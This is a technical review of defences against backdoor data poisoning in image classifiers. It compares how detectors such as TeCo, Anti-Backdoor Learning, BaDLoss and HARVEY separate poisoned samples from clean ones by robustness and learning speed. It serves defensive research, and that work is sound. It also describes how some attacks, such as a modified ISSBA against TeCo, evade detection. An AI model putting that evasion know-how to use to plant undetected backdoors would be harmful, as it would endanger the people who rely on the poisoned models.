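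Chen and colleagues tested D-BR and D-ST with ResNet-18 and a 10% poisoning rate. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, D-BR lowered the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 0.3%, with an accuracy of about 92.4%. D-ST lowered it to 1.2%, with an accuracy of 91.7%. Across four attacks on CIFAR-100, both methods kept the average success rate below 0.1%, with accuracies of 73.4% for D-BR and 67.8% for D-ST. When Chen and colleagues replaced FCT with the loss-based score from Anti-Backdoor Learning, D-BR still worked against most attacks, but Blend had a success rate of 24.7%.

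The main experiments combine a random rotation with a random shift. Chen and colleagues also tried every ordered pair from six transformations: rotation, shift, flip, crop, blur and erasing a random rectangle. Most pairs identified BadNets and Blend samples with nearly 100% precision. The double flip, which restores the original image, failed. Pairs that ended with erasing did somewhat worse, probably because the rectangle can miss the trigger. In tests of MeCa, which also alters a random patch of each image, poisoned samples looked more stable than clean ones.

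The metric at first failed on clean-label attacks because their features move only a short distance when the trigger fails. The features of a dirty-label sample move from the poisoned cluster to a different class, whereas a clean-label sample already belongs to the target class, so its features move only to the neighbouring cluster of clean target-class images. Chen and colleagues solved this by training the network a little further to push the class centres apart, which raised the squared distance between the poisoned and clean target-class clusters from 0.25 to 4.96. A high $\Delta$ therefore reflects both how easily the trigger fails and how far the features then move.

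Chen and colleagues excluded attacks such as WaNet that require control over training. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) later ran D-ST on a poisoning version of WaNet, and the attack still succeeded on 99.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. On traffic signs, the fifth of the training set that D-ST selected as clean was 10.0% poison, the same share as in the whole set, so the metric did no better than chance. Blend still succeeded 55.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 under D-ST, where Chen and colleagues had reported 0%. Zhao and Wressnegger used a faint trigger at 10% opacity, which may explain part of the difference.

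### Adversarial training and the shape of the trigger

If small changes can break a trigger, making such changes throughout training might prevent the network from learning it. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* by training on poisoned data and perturbing every image to raise the loss. This measures whether a network can learn a trigger from perturbed images, not how robust a triggered image is after training.

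The comparison covered four kinds of perturbation. An $L_\infty$ perturbation changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, and an $L_2$ perturbation has a limit on its overall size. A spatial perturbation moves pixels instead of changing their values. A perceptual perturbation limits the change in a network's internal features, as a stand-in for what people would notice.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ training did not help at ordinary budgets. The attack success rate rose with $\varepsilon$ and was still 100% at 12/255. It fell to near zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. Earlier researchers had concluded that adversarial training strengthens backdoors, and Gao and colleagues argue that they missed this later fall. Spatial training stopped BadNets at the smallest budget tested, but Blend still succeeded about 80% of the time. $L_\infty$ training at 4/255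 was enough to stop Blend. Training with any of the perturbation types suppressed WaNet.

The table compares the effective perturbation for each attack with a random one that left clean accuracy about the same.

| Attack and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ordinary training | 94.8 | 100 |
| BadNets, adversarial spatial changes | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| BadNets, random spatial changes | 83.7 | 45.0 |
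| Blend, ordinary training | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| Blend, adversarial $L_\infty$ changes | 87.2 | 4.6 |
| Blend, random noise | 86.9 | 56.9 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial changes work on patches because they easily distort the pattern. Arithmetic on their BadNets trigger, a 3×3 checkerboard, supports this. If its squares are black and white, a change of 8/255 per pixel reduces the contrast between them only from 100% to 94%. Shifting the pattern by half a pixel averages each black square with its white neighbour and turns most of the checkerboard grey.

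Blend has the opposite weakness. At 10% opacity, it changes a pixel by about 8/255 on average, if the values in the two images are independent and evenly spread. A perturbation of a few units can cancel much of that change. The blended cartoon covers the whole image, so moving the pixels slightly leaves it largely intact.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why BadNets fails at 16/255, because the checkerboard would still have 87% of its contrast. The network may have had trouble learning from such heavily perturbed images, as its low clean accuracy suggests.

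A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine the two perturbations. With small budgets for both, Gao and colleagues lowered the average attack success rate across seven triggers from 97.2% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 5.5% on CIFAR-100. But clean accuracy also fell sharply, from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

### Backdoors that survive adversarial changes and backdoors that don't

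Zhao and Wressnegger measured robustness in a network after ordinary training. They attacked every training sample with the iterative fast gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD, using five steps and changing each pixel by at most 2/255. They then computed the loss on the perturbed samples and used an automatic threshold to split the training set into a robust part, with low loss, and a vulnerable part, with high loss.

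Zhao and Wressnegger sort backdoor attacks into categories. In Category A, which contains BadNets, Trojan, Label-Consistent and Input-Aware (an attack that varies its trigger from image to image), poisoned samples are robust. In Category B, which contains Blend, WaNet and ISSBA, poisoned samples are about as vulnerable as clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the difference to visibility, arguing that a faint trigger is entangled with the ordinary features of the image, so a perturbation that disrupts those features disrupts the trigger too.

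They report the size of the vulnerable part and what fraction of it was poisoned. Given a poisoning rate of 10%, we can use those two figures to calculate the percentages of poisoned and clean samples that fell in the vulnerable part. The table lists these percentages, poisoned first, for the six attacks with that rate.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (A) | 1 / 91 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 77 |
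| Trojan (A) | 0 / 85 | 0 / 53 | 0 / 78 |
| Input-Aware (A) | 3 / 92 | 0 / 52 | 1 / 81 |
| Blend (B) | 90 / 90 | 49 / 76 | 17 / 78 |
| ISSBA (B) | 94 / 90 | 23 / 95 | 62 / 74 |
| WaNet (B) | 99 / 85 | 99 / 59 | 50 / 79 |

Category A holds on all three datasets. Category B varies much more than its description suggests. On traffic signs, WaNet samples were clearly more vulnerable than clean ones, as the second view predicts, but ISSBA samples were far more robust than clean ones. Blend samples were also far more robust than clean ones on Tiny ImageNet, where the trigger was random noise instead of a cartoon and the limit was 1/255. An attack's category therefore seems to depend on the dataset as well as the trigger.

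The WaNet result also conflicts with the step counts of Yin and colleagues, who placed WaNet among the more robust attacks. Both groups made small adversarial changes to pixels, with the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. They may have differed in whether they used WaNet's extra training images, which have disturbed warps and keep the network from learning pixel artefacts instead of the warp. Zhao and Wressnegger mention using these images. If Yin and colleagues left them out, the two groups may have tested different triggers under the same name.

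The defence, A-ABL, discards the robust part of the training set and then trains a new network on the rest with adversarial changes of up to 8/255. Each step compensates for the other's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone left the success rate of every Category A attack at 99.8% or higher, but reduced that of Category B attacks to between 3.4% and 7.6%. With both steps, the average success rate over seven attacks was 3.0%, and clean accuracy was 82.9%.

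The Input-Aware attack can succeed even when the split misses only a small amount of poisoned data. After the split, only 0.32% of the remaining CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, but ordinary training on it still gave the attack a 99.9% success rate. Adversarial training reduced this to 6.9%.

### Uneven robustness across corruptions

A triggered image may also be more robust than a clean one to some disturbances and more fragile to others. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, a detector based on this possibility. TeCo applies 15 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the predicted class, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score marks the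 image as suspect. TeCo needs only the predicted class and no clean data.

Suppose a clean image changes class at severity 2 for seven corruptions and at severity 3 for the other eight, which gives it a score of 0.5. A triggered image that changes class at severity 1 for the first seven corruptions and never for the other eight scores 2.5. The triggered image withstands a higher severity on average (3.7 compared with 2.5), but a researcher who tested only one of the first seven corruptions would call it fragile.

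Liu and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.943 for TeCo across seven attacks, five datasets and four architectures. The lowest AUC was 0.682, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer. With a ResNet on the same dataset, TeCo had an AUC of 0.915 for WaNet and 0.905 for Input-Aware, while STRIP had 0.395 and 0.283. STRIP's values are well below 0.5, which means that triggered images were less stable than clean ones under its overlays.

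The score doesn't distinguish high robustness from low, so these results don't show whether triggered or clean images are more robust overall. For example, a triggered image that withstood every corruption would score zero and be classified as clean.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the unevenness comes from training one network on two goals, which teaches it a shortcut from the trigger to the target class that works under only some corruptions. To test this, they tracked a second loss, which measures how differently the network responds to corrupted triggered images and corrupted clean ones. This loss rose as the backdoor loss fell. They then let the attacker train the network to reduce it as well. For BadNets, the AUC dropped from 0.911 to 0.675 at the lightest setting, but the attack success rate also dropped, from 95% to 30%.

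They conclude that an attacker can evade TeCo only by weakening the attack. Their ISSBA results on CIFAR-10 fit this conclusion less well, because TeCo's AUC fell to 0.591 while the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only three points. The same modified attack didn't evade TeCo on traffic signs or CIFAR-100, where the AUC stayed at about 0.91.

### Damage to the content and damage to the trigger

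Differences in what each disturbance damages explain much of the disagreement. The word added in RAP leaves the trigger word in place but makes the rest of the text harder to classify, whereas flipping an image moves a corner patch to the wrong side but leaves the object recognisable. A network that relies on an intact trigger would therefore be robust on the triggered texts and fragile on the triggered images.

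The linear example of a backdoor can make this more precise. Let $T$ be the support that the trigger gives the target class and $C$ the support that the content gives the true class. If a disturbance destroys a share $s_T$ of the first and $s_C$ of the second, the triggered image stays in the target class as long as

$$(1-s_T)\,T > (1-s_C)\,C.$$

With $T = 4C$, as in that example, the trigger can lose up to 75% of its support if the content is undamaged, and up to 87.5% if the disturbance also halves the content's support. Damage to the content weakens the evidence for the true class, which makes a triggered image more stable and a clean image less stable. The inequality also explains why triggered images return to their true class when flipped or rotated, since the content is still there when the trigger fails.

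Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, found that triggered inputs can be more or less stable than clean ones, depending on how the image is changed. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them. In one attack, the trigger makes the detector report a person who isn't there. When Zhang and colleagues placed this trigger and various ordinary objects on ten different backgrounds, three detectors' confidence in the false person stayed steady, while their confidence in the ordinary objects fluctuated. When they added small foreground patches to whole images instead, detections became less consistent for triggered images than for clean ones.

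The background result fits the distinction well, but the foreground result is weaker support than it seems. Zhang and colleagues added the foreground test to catch a different attack, in which the trigger makes real objects vanish. They attribute the foreground result to the trigger's influence on the area around it, not to damage to the trigger. They also found that stop signs, like triggers, keep a steady confidence across backgrounds. A uniform appearance may therefore be enough to make an object robust to changes around it, even without poisoning.

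Content and trigger are easiest to distinguish when the trigger is a patch. Blend, WaNet and ISSBA alter pixels that also carry the content, so almost any disturbance damages both, and the outcome depends on which is damaged more. *BATT* (2022) is an extreme case because the trigger is a transformation of the whole image. If the trigger were a rotation by a certain angle, a defender who rotated clean images to test them could activate the backdoor.

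The distinction also can't resolve Yin and colleagues' disagreement with Zhao and Wressnegger over WaNet, because both groups used the same kind of disturbance.

### Features that move and predictions that stay

The two views also rest partly on different measurements. FCT measures how far an image's features move, while STRIP, RAP and SCALE-UP measure whether the prediction or its confidence changes. Triggered inputs can therefore seem more fragile than clean ones by one measure and less fragile by the other.

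Suppose a network has a single feature and predicts the target class when that feature is above zero. A transformation moves a triggered image from 10 to 2, a squared shift of 64, and the prediction stays the same. It moves a clean image from −0.5 to 0.5, a squared shift of only 1, but the prediction flips. The triggered image is far more sensitive as measured by FCT, even though its prediction is more robust.

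Real poisoned samples may behave this way if the trigger places them deep inside the target class's region, as the large margins of successful attacks suggest. Li and colleagues found that the predictions often flip for BadNets and Blend, so FCT isn't misleading for those attacks. But a high FCT value alone doesn't show that a prediction is fragile.

In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned training samples already belong to the target class. If a rotation destroys the trigger on one of them, the network can still predict the target class from the image's content. On a test image from another class, the prediction would change once the trigger was destroyed. Measuring only poisoned training samples could therefore make a clean-label trigger look robust, while measuring new triggered inputs could make it look fragile.

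### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test would apply both kinds of damage to the same images in the same network. A researcher who knows the trigger can start with a clean image $x$ and its triggered version $x'$ and remove the trigger gradually:

$$x'_s = x' - s\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The trigger is intact at $s = 0$ and absent at $s = 1$. For WaNet, the researcher would weaken the warp instead of fading between the two images. At each value of $s$, they would also damage the content by several fixed amounts, such as by blurring everything outside a patch. They would record the predicted class, the margin and the feature shift each time, and apply the same content damage to clean images. Some of the clean images should come from the target class and have the same initial margin as the triggered ones, to control for confidence.

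Tests that use ordinary transformations, such as rotation, need one more control. The researcher rotates the triggered image, then separately rotates the clean image and adds an intact trigger afterwards. If the network predicts the target class for the second image but not the first, the rotation must have stopped the attack by damaging the trigger. If it predicts the target class for neither, the trigger's effect depends on the content around it, and the network has overfitted to more than the trigger pattern.

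If the two views are compatible, triggered images with an intact trigger should outlast clean ones at every level of content damage. Their advantage should shrink as $s$ grows and eventually reverse. A reversal at a small $s$, such as 0.1, would lend much more support to the view that triggers are fragile, because mild everyday changes would then cause it. If the reversal came only near $s = 1$, that would favour the view that training makes triggers robust.

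Li and colleagues did part of this test by moving and dimming a BadNets patch without changing the rest of the image, but they recorded only attack success rates. The most informative case to add would be WaNet on CIFAR-10, with one training run that includes the disturbed warps and one that doesn't.

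## When during training the two groups separate

Most of the robustness measurements so far come from networks that had finished training. Poisoned and clean samples differ much earlier, because a network usually fits the trigger before it has learned most of the clean images. If fitting a sample early also makes its prediction hard to change later, a defender could learn much the same from the loss in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) as from a robustness test, with almost no extra computation. Otherwise, the two measures could give different results for the same sample.

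### Two epochs to fit a trigger

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* tracks the average loss on poisoned and clean samples under nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a poisoning rate of 10%. The loss fell faster on poisoned samples under every attack. It was almost zero after two epochs for BadNets, Blend, Trojan, Dynamic, Label-Consistent and DFST, whose trigger is a change of visual style. The loss took longer to get that low for SIG and for two attacks that work on a network's internal features. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned samples also fell more slowly at lower poisoning rates, which is one reason to expect networks to learn weak backdoors later.

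According to the paper, the averages differ because a trigger gives the network one simple rule for all the poisoned samples, whereas any clean dataset contains some hard images. This implies that a network could fit the easiest clean images about as quickly as the poisoned ones, so a low loss doesn't prove that a sample contains a trigger.

The difference in loss between poisoned and clean samples doesn't last. After 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, only 26% of the 500 samples with the lowest loss (1% of the training set) were poisoned. This group contained 130 of the 5,000 poisoned samples and 370 of the 45,000 clean ones. A poisoned sample was still about three times as likely as a clean one to be in the group, but a defender who deleted it would mostly have deleted clean images. The poisoned share of the lowest-loss 1% was 21% for a subset of ImageNet and 89% for traffic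 signs. Training on traffic signs used a learning rate ten times smaller, so the clean samples may have had less opportunity to reach a similarly low loss.

### Holding the clean samples back

The defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* keeps the difference open with a change to the loss, called local gradient ascent. For the first 20 epochs, the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(\ell(x,y) - \gamma)\,\ell(x,y)\big],$$

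where $\ell$ is the loss on one sample and $\gamma = 0.5$. While a sample's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ for the sample's label, so the network never becomes very sure of most clean images.

The rule also applies to poisoned samples, and the paper's only explanation for why they escape it is that their loss falls so fast. The size of the gradient probably explains how a fast drop lets them escape. The push on a sample is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to its label, so the push is about 40 times weaker at a loss of 0.01 than at 0.5. A sample whose loss drops well below the threshold in a few large steps is therefore pushed back only weakly and can stay there, while one whose loss drifts just below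 the threshold is pushed straight back up.

With this rule in place, every sample in the lowest-loss 1% was poisoned in the BadNets tests on all three datasets. The defender sets this 1% aside, trains on the full dataset for 60 more epochs to recover accuracy, and then spends 20 epochs raising the loss on that 1%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Blend still succeeded 16% of the time, and an attack that combines existing image features did so 30% of the time.

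Unlearning works with only a tenth of the poisoned samples because they all link the same kind of trigger to the same class. On CIFAR-10, unlearning that link from 500 poisoned samples also weakens it for the other 4,500. Deleting the 500 and retraining left the BadNets success rate at 100%.

But the first stage can fail completely. Wu and colleagues ran the defence in BackdoorBench against the Label-Consistent attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 isolated samples were poisoned, but at 5% none were. If these rates are fractions of the whole training set, the 10% attack puts a trigger on every image in the target class, since each class makes up a tenth of the data. The network could then learn to identify the class by the trigger alone. At 5%, half the class has no trigger, so the network must also learn what the objects look like.

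### Poisoned samples that are slow to fit

In BackdoorBench's training runs, the loss usually fell faster on poisoned samples. With BadNets, however, the loss on poisoned samples was sometimes no lower than on clean ones, even though the attack success rate on test images was well above the clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues suspect that random changes to the training images cut off the small trigger.

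This is plausible because random cropping can remove the trigger. One common augmentation pads a 32-pixel image with 4 pixels on each side and crops it back to 32 pixels at a random position. A 3×3 patch in the corner would survive whole in 31% of crops and disappear completely in 40%. Without its trigger, a poisoned sample is an image with a false label, so its loss is high. The attack still works on test images because they keep the whole trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* left out such augmentations when it measured the loss under its nine attacks, which may be why BadNets looked so easy to fit there.

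Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, also found exceptions among other attacks. They tracked the loss for 50 epochs under seven attacks on CIFAR-10, including small patches, blended patterns, a sinusoidal wave and a trigger based on image frequencies. The average loss curve for each attack differed from the clean one, but the network learned some attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly. Two opposing ideas about backdoors can therefore both be right: a trigger is a simple feature that makes the label easy to predict, but a poisoned sample also conflicts with the image's natural features, which makes it harder to fit until the network has learned the trigger.

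Their defence, BaDLoss, looks for any unusual loss history instead of a low loss. The defender includes 250 images known to be clean in the training data, trains for 30 epochs and records every sample's loss at each epoch. This gives each sample $i$ a list of losses $\mathbf{s}_i$, one per epoch. The sample's score grows with its distance from the 50 most similar clean lists $\mathbf{g}$:

$$\text{score}(i) \propto \sum_{\mathbf{g}} \|\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{g}\|_2.$$

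Suppose a typical clean image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 over three epochs. A quickly learned poisoned sample with losses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 is at a Euclidean distance of 1.8 from it, and a slowly learned one with losses of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.8 is at a distance of 1.5. Both stand out by distance, but a search for low losses would find only the first.

Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on datasets that contained several attacks at once. It reduced the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on traffic signs, compared with 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defences. But it discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, so even a perfect ranking would have discarded over a third of the clean images. The result shows that most poisoned samples rank in the more unusual part of the dataset, but it doesn't show that their loss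 histories are distinctive enough to identify them individually.

### Gradients that agree and samples that stay learned

The loss shows how well a network fits a sample, but not how that sample changes the weights. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For a single weight, it is usually defined as

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[g])^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of one sample's loss with respect to that weight. If three samples have gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the ratio is 150. If they have gradients of 2, −1 and 2, the average is the same but the ratio is only 0.5, because the samples pull the weight in different directions.

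Averaged over the network's weights, the ratio stayed high for longer on poisoned samples than on clean ones. The average gradient was also larger for poisoned samples, even though their low loss should make their individual gradients small. Gradients that point in similar directions don't cancel out in the average, so many small ones can add up to more than a few large ones that point in different directions. With more poison or a stronger trigger, both measures were lower for poisoned samples, which fits the idea that the network finishes learning them sooner.

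The gradients in BackdoorBench describe how training changes the weights, whereas Yin and colleagues explained PGD step counts using gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels. A large gradient in BackdoorBench therefore doesn't mean that a small change to the image would flip the prediction.

Wu and colleagues also counted forgetting events, in which the network classifies a training sample correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. Once the network had learned a poisoned sample, it rarely forgot it. This is the closest of these training measurements to a measure of robustness, because predictions for poisoned samples survive the weight changes of each further epoch. However, the test is lenient because those changes come partly from training on the poisoned samples themselves, so they tend to reinforce the backdoor, unlike random weight noise.

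### Clusters that form early and clusters that form late

A network could also separate the two groups in its internal features before or after it separates them by loss. *CSC* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned samples form isolated clusters early in training, with the trigger as the dominant feature. Its defence, Cluster Segregation Concealment, groups features from the early epochs with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for densely packed points, and picks out suspicious clusters by their density and mix of classes. It then gives the samples in those clusters a new label that matches no real class and fine-tunes the classifier, so that the trigger leads to this empty class instead of the attacker's target. Across twelve attacks and four datasets, the average attack success rate fell to nearly zero.

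Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, found that when the two groups separate depends on the attack. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs and drew two-dimensional maps of the features in its last hidden layer. They also estimated the mutual information $I(X;T)$ between the images $X$ and their features $T$, which measures how much the features reveal about the images. A high value means that the features preserve many of the differences between images.

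In an ordinary network, each image produces its own exact features, so $I(X;T)$ would equal the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the network had learned. Liu and colleagues added random noise inside the network so that only differences larger than the noise counted. $I(X;T)$ then typically rose as the network learned to tell images apart and fell as it discarded details that didn't help with classification. The table summarises what happened to the poisoned samples.

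| Attack | Features early in training | Features later in training | $I(X;T)$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Separate cluster | Separate cluster that divides into smaller ones | Above clean samples |
| Blend | Compact, separate cluster | Small, detached cluster | Close to zero |
| WaNet | Mixed with clean samples | Loose cluster | Above Blend |
| Label-Consistent | Scattered among clean clusters | Merged into the target class | Below clean samples |

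Liu and colleagues explain the BadNets result by the small size of the patch, which leaves the rest of the image intact. The network first groups the samples by their trigger, then also learns what objects they show. This fits the finding that PGD often returns triggered images to their true class, which requires the network to still represent the object. In Blend, the second image degrades the whole picture, and the network keeps little besides the trigger.

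The WaNet and Label-Consistent results limit the claim that poisoned samples form isolated clusters early. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a two-dimensional map may not show a cluster that exists in the full set of features. But a defender who relied on clusters from the first few epochs would have the most trouble with WaNet if the network hadn't separated WaNet's poisoned samples by then.

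Liu and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the features and the network's predicted probabilities, $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, for each class. They treat a high value as a sign of confident predictions. At the end of training, it was about the same for BadNets and clean samples but lower for Blend and WaNet samples, which would suggest that the network's predictions were less confident for Blend and WaNet.

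However, this measure can't establish how confident the network is within a single class. If the network gave every poisoned sample the same prediction, such as 99.99% for the target class, the mutual information would be zero because the predictions wouldn't vary with the features. The low value for Blend could therefore mean that the network was uniformly certain of the target class. This reading is at least as plausible, since Blend's success rate was nearly 100% in other experiments. The margin, or the probability of the label, would have been a more direct measure of confidence.

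The poisoning rate also affects what a defender can see at the class level. About half of the images labelled as the target class were poisoned at a 10% rate, compared with about 9% at a 1% rate. At the 1% rate, $I(X;T)$ for the whole class ended up almost indistinguishable from that of other classes.

### Training a network to know the poison

Most defences that use early learning try to identify clean samples or catch the poison before the clean samples catch up. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, instead train a network to be as backdoored as possible and use it to find the poison. The reasoning is that a network learns the backdoor more easily than the real task, so a specialist in the backdoor is easier to train than a specialist in clean images. Their defence, HARVEY, needs no clean data and works in four stages:

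1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs and treat the half with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. Train a new reference network in rounds. In each round, it learns suspect samples for ten epochs, unlearns the apparently clean ones for one epoch, and splits the whole dataset again. The half of the new suspect group with the lowest loss becomes the training data for the next round.
3. Use the reference network from the first round to recover clean images from the final suspect group.
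4. Train the final network on everything that now counts as clean.

Like MeCa, this procedure widens a partial difference by training on it. For Blend on CIFAR-10, the split stabilized after about ten rounds. The third stage is necessary because the reference network becomes so biased towards the target class that it no longer separates poisoned samples from clean images of that class. The first-round network still retains some information about ordinary images and separates the two better.

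HARVEY splits the data with a reversed form of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let $p_k$ be the network's probability for class $k$, and let $q_k$ be the probability according to the label, which is 1 for the labelled class $y$ and 0 for the others. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. The reversed form swaps the two:

$$L_{\mathrm{RCE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k.$$

The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Zhao and Wressnegger replace the zeros with a small number $\varepsilon$ and write $C = -\log\varepsilon$. The labelled class contributes nothing because $\log 1 = 0$, and each other class contributes $p_k C$. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

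$$L_{\mathrm{RCE}} = C\sum_{k \ne y} p_k = C(1-p_y).$$

The loss ranges from 0, when the network gives the label a probability of 1, to $C$, when it gives the label a probability of 0. HARVEY treats a sample as suspect if its loss is below $C/2$. Setting $C(1-p_y) = C/2$ gives $p_y = 0.5$ regardless of $\varepsilon$, so a sample is suspect when the reference network gives its label a probability above 0.5.

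The paper's values for $\varepsilon$ and the threshold don't agree. Zhao and Wressnegger state that $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and that the threshold is 4.6052, but $10^{-5}$ gives $C \approx 11.51$ and a threshold of 5.76. A threshold of 4.6052 fits $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, which gives $C \approx 9.21$. The paper's histograms also fit $10^{-4}$, since their loss axis ends at 9 or 10. If the code really combined $10^{-5}$ with 4.6052, the cut-off would be a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

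The reversed loss also matters less than the paper suggests. Cross-entropy for a labelled sample is $-\log p_y$, and both losses fall as $p_y$ rises, so they rank samples in the same order. When HARVEY takes the half with the lowest loss, it would therefore select the same samples with either loss. The choice of loss could matter only when HARVEY uses a fixed threshold, and a cross-entropy threshold of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ would have the same effect as $C/2$.

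In an ablation test, Zhao and Wressnegger replaced the reversed loss with ordinary cross-entropy, apparently with a threshold of 5.0. Accuracy after a Blend attack fell from 93.4% to 87.8%. But a cross-entropy of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%, so this version would have discarded nearly any sample whose label the reference network gave even a slight probability. This lenient cut-off probably caused the fall in accuracy. The reversed loss does have a fixed range, with an obvious midpoint for a defender to choose as the threshold.

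With the HARVEY defence, the six attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded on an average of 0.8% of triggered images. Accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.8% without a defence. WaNet had the highest success rate, at 1.2%. Anti-Backdoor Learning left WaNet with a success rate of 55.8% on the same network, but reduced the rate to 4.1% on a smaller WideResNet.

HARVEY caught at least 98.5% of the poisoned samples in each of these ResNet-18 tests, but between a quarter and just under half of the samples it discarded were clean. A deliberately trained network can therefore separate the groups almost completely, but ordinary training may not separate them as well, since the reference network is trained for many epochs to unlearn clean images.

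### From fast learning to robustness

The argument that fast learning leads to robustness has three steps, and the evidence for each is uneven. The network fits poisoned samples first, training then has more time to increase their margins, and larger margins take larger disturbances to overcome.

| Step | Evidence during training | Evidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| The network fits poisoned samples first | Loss curves for most attacks, with exceptions for BadNets and others | – |
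| Poisoned samples keep a larger margin | Low early loss implies it, but many clean samples catch up | Indirect, from confidence and loss |
| The larger margin withstands more disturbance | No direct measurement | PGD step counts, without matching samples by margin |

The second step can hold even after the loss gap has almost closed. In a task with two classes, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose the margin grows at a rate $a/(1+e^m)$, where $a$ measures how easily the network learns the sample. If the margin starts at zero, it satisfies $m + e^m = 1 + at$ at time $t$. The table compares a clean sample with $a = 1$ and a poisoned one with $a = 10$.

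| Time | Clean margin | Poisoned margin | Difference in margin | Clean loss | Poisoned loss | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 1.73 | 0.496 | 0.107 | 0.389 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 2.39 | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.90 | 2.33 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Between times 1 and 100, the difference in loss shrinks about 40-fold, while the difference in margin settles near $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The poisoned sample always ranks first in this model, even though a defender who plotted the losses would think that the clean sample had caught up. In the BadNets test, however, 370 of the 500 images with the lowest loss were clean by epoch 20, so these had overtaken most of the poisoned images in loss and, at least roughly, in margin.

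The third step is weaker still, because training can increase a margin without moving the image much farther from the decision boundary. In the linear example with image content and a trigger, if the trigger's weight is $w$, the triggered image has a score of $w-1$ and lies $(w-1)/\sqrt{1+w^2}$ from the boundary. Raising $w$ from 4 to 100 increases the score from 3 to 99, but the distance only from 0.73 to 0.99. The network's confidence grows much more than the distance because the larger weight also makes the score fall faster when something damages the trigger.

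### Attacks that are easy to learn and easy to disturb

Blend and WaNet provide the clearest evidence that the two signals differ, because a network can evidently learn their triggers easily even though small pixel changes can disrupt them. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images, poisoned samples from both attacks were at least as vulnerable as clean ones. HARVEY instead identifies poisoned samples by how well a network can learn them. With the same dataset and poisoning rate, it later identified 100% of the Blend samples and 98.5% of the WaNet samples, and discarded only about 5% of clean samples.

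A weakness of this comparison is that HARVEY's reference network exaggerates the backdoor, while the robustness test used an ordinary network. However, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also found a loss of almost zero for Blend after two epochs of ordinary training, on a different architecture. It reported no loss curve for WaNet.

A measurement from very early in training supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues' feature-consistency metric, which identifies BadNets and Blend samples by their sensitivity to rotations and shifts, already works after two epochs. The loss on these samples should have been very low by then, so the network had probably learned the trigger quickly and in a form that these transformations easily disrupted.

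With random cropping, slow learning could even be a sign of a robust backdoor. Cropping keeps the training loss on BadNets samples high because many crops remove the trigger, but the other crops show the trigger in different positions. Li and colleagues found that training on transformed poisoned images made triggers much more robust to transformations. Of two BadNets networks, the one whose loss falls more slowly might therefore have the backdoor that better survives a shift. Nobody measured both loss and robustness in the same network in those experiments, so this remains a prediction.

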